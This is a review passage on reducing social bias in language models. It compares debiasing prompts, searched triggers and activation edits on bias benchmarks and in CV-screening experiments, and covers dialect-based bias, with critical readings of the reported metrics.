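### Turning searched triggers into instructions

Gradient search has not disappeared entirely. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Search and Refinement*, used it to find triggers against gender bias and then rewrote them as readable instructions. They worked with about 8,000 questions about gender, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For a trigger s and a question x, the search minimises

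−log P(preferred answer | s, x) + α log P(rejected answer | s, x)

This objective has the same structure as the one Sheng and colleagues used in 2020, with good and bad answers in place of sentences with good and bad regard. The search started from 20 random tokens and took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics card. It used Llama2-Alpaca, a version of Llama 2 7B that the researchers chose because it was biased. They used another model to evaluate answers to new questions, and kept only the triggers that improved those answers.

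The triggers were mostly nonsense, with a few meaningful fragments such as "Stern response" and "myth". To make them readable, the researchers used ChatGPT to compare answers with and without a trigger, infer what the trigger might mean, and rewrite it. They then trained a small model on these rewritings to turn any of the triggers into an instruction suited to a particular question. The wording changes with every input, so the result is no longer a trigger in the original sense.

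They compared this method with the raw triggers and with the fixed plain-English instruction that Yang and colleagues used on CrowS-Pairs. In these results for Llama2-Alpaca, the first two columns are BBQ bias scores for gender, and the last is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 5, of answers to open questions about gender.

| Prompt | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | Answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
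| None | 1.07 | 0.80 | 3.27 |
| Raw trigger | 0.68 | 0.59 | 3.51 |
| Fixed plain instruction | 0.71 | 0.58 | 3.68 |
| Rewritten trigger | 0.52 | 0.38 | 3.77 |

The raw triggers, which took a day of computation to find, reduced the measured bias of the model used in the search. A plain two-sentence instruction that anyone could have written matched them on bias and led to better answers.

The raw triggers were even less effective on other models. They barely reduced gender bias in two versions of Alibaba's Qwen and in GPT-3.5, while the rewritten ones helped. Kraft's German trigger had also worked on GPT-3, perhaps because it contained ordinary words with a relevant meaning, which rewriting adds deliberately. No published study appears to have tested a raw gradient-searched mitigation trigger on a model current at the end of 2026.

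It is unclear how much the search contributes to the rewritten instructions. Xu, Fu and colleagues tested the method without the selection step and without the rewriting, but they did not give the rewriting model a random string in place of a searched trigger. A model trained to write helpful instructions might do just as well without the search.

The paper also overstates the method's effect when it claims that bias at least halves in every model. On clear questions, the bias score fell by 37% for Qwen2 7B, from 4.64 to 2.93, and by 43% for Qwen2.5 7B. The plain instruction raised these scores, from 4.64 to 5.04 for Qwen2 and from 1.21 to 1.75 for Qwen2.5. The comparison reports bias scores for BBQ but not accuracy, so any of the prompts may have led to more evasive answers.

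### Newer comparisons and the same blind spot

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of debiasing prompts, tested four prompting methods and four training methods on seven models. It used only BBQ's ambiguous questions, leaving out the clear ones, and counted an answer as free of bias if it was some form of "Unknown" or named the person who did not fit the stereotype.

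| Prompt | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| Warning about the type of bias | 61.3% | 56.5% |
| Check the answer and remove bias | 91.3% | 79.2% |
| Rewrite the question first | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| Think step by step | 92.0% | 92.5% |

The training methods did much worse on Qwen3 8B, at 40% to 47%. Prompting also beat training on average for the other open models. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts worked better on larger models.

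These scores reflect a model's willingness to withhold an answer more than its bias. The question listed only the two people and told the model to choose one, so an unbiased model choosing at random would score 50%, about the same as Qwen3 8B without a debiasing prompt. A model would score 100% if it answered "Unknown" to everything, but also if it always named the person who did not fit the stereotype, which would be a consistent bias in the other direction. The results show that prompts can stop these models from guessing, but they don't show whether the models still answer when the text contains the answer.

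The prompts ranked differently on another of the study's tests, a five-round conversation in which automated judges checked for biased or unsafe replies. The simple warning did far better there, raising Qwen3 8B's score from 80% to 96%. Rewriting the question helped less, because this sometimes changed its meaning.

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, September 2026) turned five techniques from research on human prejudice into instructions for models. One has the model recognise a stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, and replace it with a neutral or evidence-based view. Others have it imagine someone who defies the stereotype, or take the point of view of the person being stereotyped. The researchers supplied these steps as examples in the prompt, through further training, and as a guide for revising the model's first answer. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B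 and Qwen3.5-27B.

Guided revision, alone and combined with training, had the two best average ranks across five bias benchmarks on every model, ahead of eleven earlier methods. Revision alone ranked first on the two larger models. The five psychological techniques gave similar results, so the choice of technique seems to matter less than having the model revisit its answer. A second round lengthens the conversation and adds computation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, give this as a reason to look for alternatives to prompting.

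Raj and colleagues also tested whether the approach extends to groups it has not covered. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they drew the training examples from gender and measured bias on other dimensions. Bias fell by up to 14.8% according to the abstract, or 14.8 percentage points according to the introduction. These can be very different amounts when the starting bias is small. The test also appears to have involved training the model on the gender examples, so it is not evidence that a prompt alone reduces bias for unseen groups.

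The researchers checked for side effects with questions about common sense and school science. Accuracy held up, which they see as indirect evidence that the model was not just suppressing its answers. But those questions aren't about social groups, so a model that became evasive only when a question mentioned a woman and a man, or a Muslim and a Christian, would still do well on them. The clear half of BBQ is the natural test for this, but BBQ's bias score leaves out evasive answers. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models handle social cues differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well.

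### Eight debiasing prompts on four models

Sivakumar and colleagues, a team at Apple, tried a wider range of prompts on their sentences with a pronoun and two occupations. The table gives the average gender skew across the 40 occupations, without regard to direction, in percentage points, where lower is better:

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
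| No debiasing | 27.8 | 9.9 | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| Instruction to be fair | 25.8 | 11.8 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Explain the stereotypes, then answer | 29.0 | 9.0 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
| Answer again without bias | 29.6 | 10.6 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
| Instruction plus self-reflection | 28.5 | no answers | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Fair role plus self-reflection | 28.6 | 9.9 | 30.0 | 28.1 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
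| "All" statement against the stereotype | 18.1 | 29.0 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| "Most" statement against the stereotype | 9.3 | 18.1 | 12.3 | 19.9 |

The first figure for Mistral 7B comes from a second baseline in the paper, because the main Mistral baseline is identical to Llama 3 8B's in every column, which is probably a copying error.

The five prompts that told a model to be fair or to reflect on its answer had little effect on bias, and some slightly increased it. Llama 3 70B responded to one by rewriting the sentences instead of answering the questions.

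The placeholder method did much better. It first replaces the original terms with neutral ones, so that the model can reason about the sentence without the stereotype, and then asks the question again with the original words. Bias fell by 80% in Llama 3 8B and by 36% to 43% in the other three models. Accuracy in unambiguous sentences stayed at 98% for Llama 3 70B, but dropped from 95% to 90% for Llama 3 8B and from 93% to 77% for Falcon.

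The last two prompts made a false claim that reversed the stereotype, such as that all or most flutists are men and all or most drummers are women. They reduced bias in three of the models but increased it in Llama 3 70B, which had much less bias to begin with, because the model then favoured the opposite stereotype. To use these prompts, a developer would also have to know the stereotype for every occupation in advance, much as the adjective method requires knowing which group a prompt is about.

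Any change of wording can change a bias score, so such comparisons need a control. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on BBQ with 22 combinations of prompts and averaged repeated runs. The score varied from 0.11 to 0.32 for ambiguous questions about age, and from 0.01 to 0.17 for those about disability. A single debiasing prompt could therefore look successful just because its wording suited the model. As a control for their false claims, Sivakumar and colleagues also tested irrelevant statements, such as "all people are alive". Llama 3 8B's bias was 28.9 with these statements and 27.8 without any addition, so a change of wording alone does not explain the effect of the false claims.

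### What the correlations show

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no debiasing prompt worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. The placeholder method reduced the level of gender bias in all four models, but their conclusion relies heavily on a different measure, the correlation between a model's biases before and after prompting. For gender, this correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models with ordinary prompts. With the placeholder method, it was 0.69 in Llama 3 8B and between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models.

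A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers follow the same pattern, not whether they have the same size. If xᵢ is the bias for occupation i before prompting and yᵢ the bias afterwards, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Suppose a prompt multiplies every bias by the same number c. The top of the fraction becomes c × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² and the bottom becomes |c| × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², so r is 1 for any positive c, however small. In these invented figures, negative numbers mean that the model links the occupation with women:

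| Occupation | No prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −40 | −20 | −2 | 40 |
| Secretary | −20 | −10 | −1 | 20 |
| Lawyer | 20 | 10 | 1 | −20 |
| Carpenter | 40 | 20 | 2 | −40 |
| Average size | 30 | 15 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Correlation with no prompt | | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Prompt B removes 95% of the bias but still has the highest possible correlation. Prompt C completely eliminates the pattern without making the model any less biased.

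Real models came close to both cases. The ordinary task instructions cut Llama 3 70B's average bias from 22% to 10%. Bias fell by more than half in both the ambiguous sentences (from 38% to 17%) and the clear ones (from 5.6% to 2.7%), while the correlation remained 0.94. With the "all" statement against the stereotype, the same model's correlation was −0.80 and its bias was almost three times as high as without the statement.

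The high correlations show that the remaining bias follows the old stereotypes, so the prompt has weakened the pattern without replacing it. They don't show why the bias shrank, because evasion can produce the same numbers as a real improvement. If a model answers "Unknown" to half of all questions at random, every occupation's bias halves and the correlation stays at 1. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy on the clear sentences rose slightly, from 96.5% to 98.0%, which is evidence against evasion.

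For biases other than gender, Sivakumar and colleagues report results only for Llama 3 8B, using clear questions from a shorter version of BBQ. With an ordinary prompt, the correlations were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

These figures are hard to compare with the one for gender, which covers 40 occupations. Age has only two classes, old and not old, each measured in five runs. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a correlation near 1 shows little more than that the model's bias had the same direction before and after prompting. The lower figures for religion and nationality may mean that prompting changed the pattern more, but they may also reflect a less predictable relationship across more groups.

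For these groups, the paper reports the effect of debiasing prompts on accuracy and on the correlation, but not on the amount of bias. Accuracy fell in nearly every case, sometimes steeply:

| Clear questions about | No debiasing | Answer again | Fair role plus self-reflection | Placeholders first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.7% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| Nationality | 91.4% | 81.9% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
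| Physical appearance | 76.5% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Religion | 80.6% | 65.7% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Socio-economic status | 94.0% | 78.8% | 72.7% | 90.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 92.1% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 89.7% |

The table does not separate evasive answers from wrong ones, but the accuracy losses fit what Yang and colleagues found on the full benchmark. The losses also count against the placeholder method, which looked best for gender but lowered accuracy by 17 points on questions about appearance.

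All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts, but their results support this only loosely. Llama 3 70B scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at 47% to Llama 3 8B's 30%. Yet the placeholder method reduced both the bias and the correlation more in the 8B model.

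## Fairness instructions in hiring decisions, compared with edits inside the model

An instruction to be fair may have less effect in a hiring decision, which involves pages of other text, than on a benchmark question that is short and clearly about bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such instructions on CVs. They then used the same CVs to test an edit to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

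### The same CV under different names

The researchers took up to 120 real CVs from information technology and made versions of each with typically Black and White names and with male and female pronouns. The model read one CV at a time and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the candidate should get an interview. The CVs were otherwise the same, so any difference in interview rates between two groups must come from the names and pronouns.

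Every prompt included one of four instructions:

1. A reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A warning not to discriminate in either direction, taken from an earlier study in which it had worked well.
3. Advice to check the assessment for hidden assumptions.
4. A three-paragraph statement of fairness principles, which warned that favouring any race replaces one bias with another.

In the simple test, the prompt gave little information about the job. In the realistic tests, it named the employer (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and included a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

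The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White ones. Each figure is an average over the four instructions, calculated from the paper's raw data.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
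| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The company details increased the gap in every model, though by very different amounts. Women also got more interviews than men, usually by a smaller margin. The bias was about as large when the researchers deleted Meta's passages about diversity, which could have encouraged the models to favour Black and female candidates. It also appeared with Palantir's description and a job in Texas.

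None of the instructions was reliable. Averaged over the seven models, the racial gap with Meta's details ranged from 6.4 points with the second instruction to 8.4 with the fourth, which was the longest and most explicit. With the second instruction, Mistral's gap was only 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other instructions, but Gemini's was 11, twice its gap with the third.

Having the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering reduced bias in some cases. When the prompt included Meta's details, Gemini's gap fell to 0.2 points, but it rose back to 7.2 when the prompt also asked for the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks say the bias was absent when models reasoned without the top-10% instruction, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 3.8 points.

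The reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's race or gender, but neither appeared among its stated reasons. It recommended one CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Its stated reasons for rejecting Baker included the CV's format and the candidate's mostly military and government experience, though it had listed the same concerns about Williams.

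Every prompt in the experiment contained a fairness instruction. The results therefore show that bias remained despite the instructions, but they don't show whether the instructions reduced it, or by how much.

Second, the models accepted far more candidates in the simple test, which leaves fewer borderline cases where a name could change the decision. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% with Meta's details. With Meta's details, the odds of an interview were about 1.6 times as high for Black candidates as for White ones. The same ratio at an 87% acceptance rate would give a gap of five to six percentage points. Mistral's gap in the simple test was 1.9 points, so the difference in acceptance rates could explain only part of the increase.

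### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

A model's activations at each layer are a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. If the points for texts about Black people tend to lie in a different place from those for texts about White people, the direction from one group's average to the other's encodes race. The edit moves every point to the same position along that direction.

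1. Run the model on short, artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, in versions that differ in race or gender. At each layer, average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation, so that a few highly variable numbers do not dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
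3. Find each group's average position along the direction, r₁ · u and r₂ · u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a CV, replace every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token. The weights stay the same.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and both numbers have the same standard deviation. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The positions along u are 7 and 2, and the midpoint is 4.5. The edit moves the first average back by 2.5 units along u and the second forward by 2.5, so both end up at (3.5, 3).

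The method requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. The table gives the racial gap before and after the edit, again averaged over the four instructions. Negative numbers mean that the model favoured White candidates.

| Model | Meta's details | Meta's details, college instead of name | General Motors' details, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
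| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 |

The edit worked much better than the instructions alone. According to the paper's abstract, the remaining bias is "typically under 1%, always below 2.5%", which is true of these averages but not of every prompt. The edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with the third instruction, and in the college test it favoured White candidates by 4.5 points with the second.

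### What the edit changes besides the gap

The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to measure any loss of capability. The next table gives the MMLU scores, and the interview rates for prompts with Meta's details, all in percent.

| Model | White candidates | Black candidates | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 → 33.2 | 45.5 → 32.7 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
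| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 → 66.9 | 58.6 → 67.1 | 73.2 → 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 → 86.5 | 85.1 → 86.9 | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 → 79.5 | 80.7 → 79.1 | 75.7 → 75.2 |

MMLU scores barely changed for two of the models, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. The edit also raised that model's interview rates from 48% and 59% for the two racial groups to 67% for both. Removing a racial preference alone should have left the new rate between the two old ones, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, which fits Gemma-2 better than Gemma-3.

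In Mistral, the gap closed because the rate for Black candidates, which had been higher, fell, while the rate for White candidates hardly changed. By the measure of Mittelstadt and colleagues, this looks like levelling down, but the comparison with medical care is imperfect because an employer with a fixed number of interviews cannot give one group more without giving another fewer.

The college test is the best evidence that the edit does more than hide a reaction to names. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, although the texts used to find the direction were unrelated to these colleges. The reduction also suggests the models were responding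 to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

Yet the edit does not erase race from the model and, like a trigger, works only while it is in use. Even then, it can leave part of the difference between the groups in place, because dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 usually tilts u away from the line between the two averages. In the example above, if the second number had twice the standard deviation of the first, a third of the distance between the averages would remain after the edit. A classifier might still tell the groups apart, as Gonen and Goldberg's did with debiased word vectors. Karvonen and Marks do not report such a test. Their stated aim was to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, not to remove every association with them.

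Such edits do not always carry over to new prompts either. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work that roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but generalised poorly when the prompt's format changed. *Fairness Pruning* looks for individual neurons that react to demographic attributes, in order to change the network's structure instead of editing its activations at run time. So far its tests cover only models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it concentrates on locating the bias.

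### Hiring studies from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of instructions and edits on a model released in 2026, but several have examined parts of it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White, and the prompt contained no instruction against bias. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. Nine of the later models significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favoured women.

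This supports the direction of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found, though the gaps were much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap. That is encouraging, but the prompt gave only the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date. The models in the earlier study also looked almost fair until the prompt included a long company description. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which had Gemma and Llama models assess 111 CVs for an IT job, found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups.

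Part of the bias seems to come from the training that makes models follow instructions and human norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this training. The training increased the advantage of female and Black candidates about fivefold. Across the trained models, women were 13% more likely than equally qualified men to be selected, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected, a disadvantage that the training had increased. An edit along the model's directions for race and gender is not designed to correct the bias against disabled candidates.

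Which group a model favours can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. The male and female versions differed in stereotyped wording, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women, as well as in names and pronouns.

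Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with training in fairness. In a smaller experiment that varied the wording separately, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing the recruiter but only one of four playing the expert. This is modest evidence that a prompt can help. The expert also had more experience and used a standardised method, so the fairness training may not explain the difference. Male-coded wording raised the estimates in all four models in both roles.

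*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and found that they gave female candidates lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive, "agentic" language. Communal language partly reversed this effect. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. An instruction that corrects for a preference in favour of women could therefore increase bias against them when the advertisement uses agentic language.

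### Fair answers and biased associations

Karvonen and Marks asked about one candidate at a time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that comparisons can reveal bias that such questions miss. Their paper, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, expands the 2024 study that adapted the Implicit Association Test to text.

They began with standard tests, on which GPT-4 looked almost unbiased. It correctly declined to answer 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a list of words and had them assign each word to one of two groups. The score is

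bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

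A second test looked for these associations in the model's decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided who should get which role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary job and the White candidate for an executive job. Its decisions were less biased when Bai and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time.

A model could therefore invite more Black candidates to interviews and still steer them towards lower-status jobs. Testing a fix only on yes-or-no decisions would miss this. The groups were often named explicitly here, so the weakness lies in the choice of task, not just the choice of cue. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast between explicit and implicit bias in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

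Bai and colleagues caution against aiming for a model with no such associations, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes. This is a reason to use an internal edit only for tasks such as screening CVs, and not for detecting discrimination.

### When dialect is the only clue

In other cases, the prompt never mentions the group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymised CVs adapted to Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from the candidate's languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Asking for an explanation sometimes increased the bias, whereas brief reasoning had reduced Gemini's bias in the experiment with Meta's details.

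Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, examined dialect, a less obvious clue. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English from an existing dataset that pairs each one with a translation into standard American English, so only the dialect differed within each pair. A model read one version and predicted what the writer was like. They also used unpaired tweets and got similar results.

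Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive when it was asked about them directly, but all negative when it was given only text in African American English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a single text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Among defendants convicted of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of those who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who used standard English.

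Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated each model's strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown the dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The associations with the group's name improved greatly, while the small change for dialect was not significant. This closely fits the definition of masking. The result comes from training, not a prompt, but a trigger or instruction tested only on phrases such as "The Black person" could fail in the same way. One likely cause, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), is that the models that score answers during such training often rate standard English above African American English.

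Nobody appears to have tested Karvonen and Marks's edit on dialect. Its success with colleges is a hopeful sign, because the model had to infer race there too. Dialect may be harder, since a model can react to it without identifying the writer as Black, as OLMo2 did in tests by Tonneau and colleagues.

Both problems can occur together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate equivalent tweets in the two dialects, separately or next to each other, and found more bias when the models compared them directly. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants' written answers would be asking for this kind of comparison.
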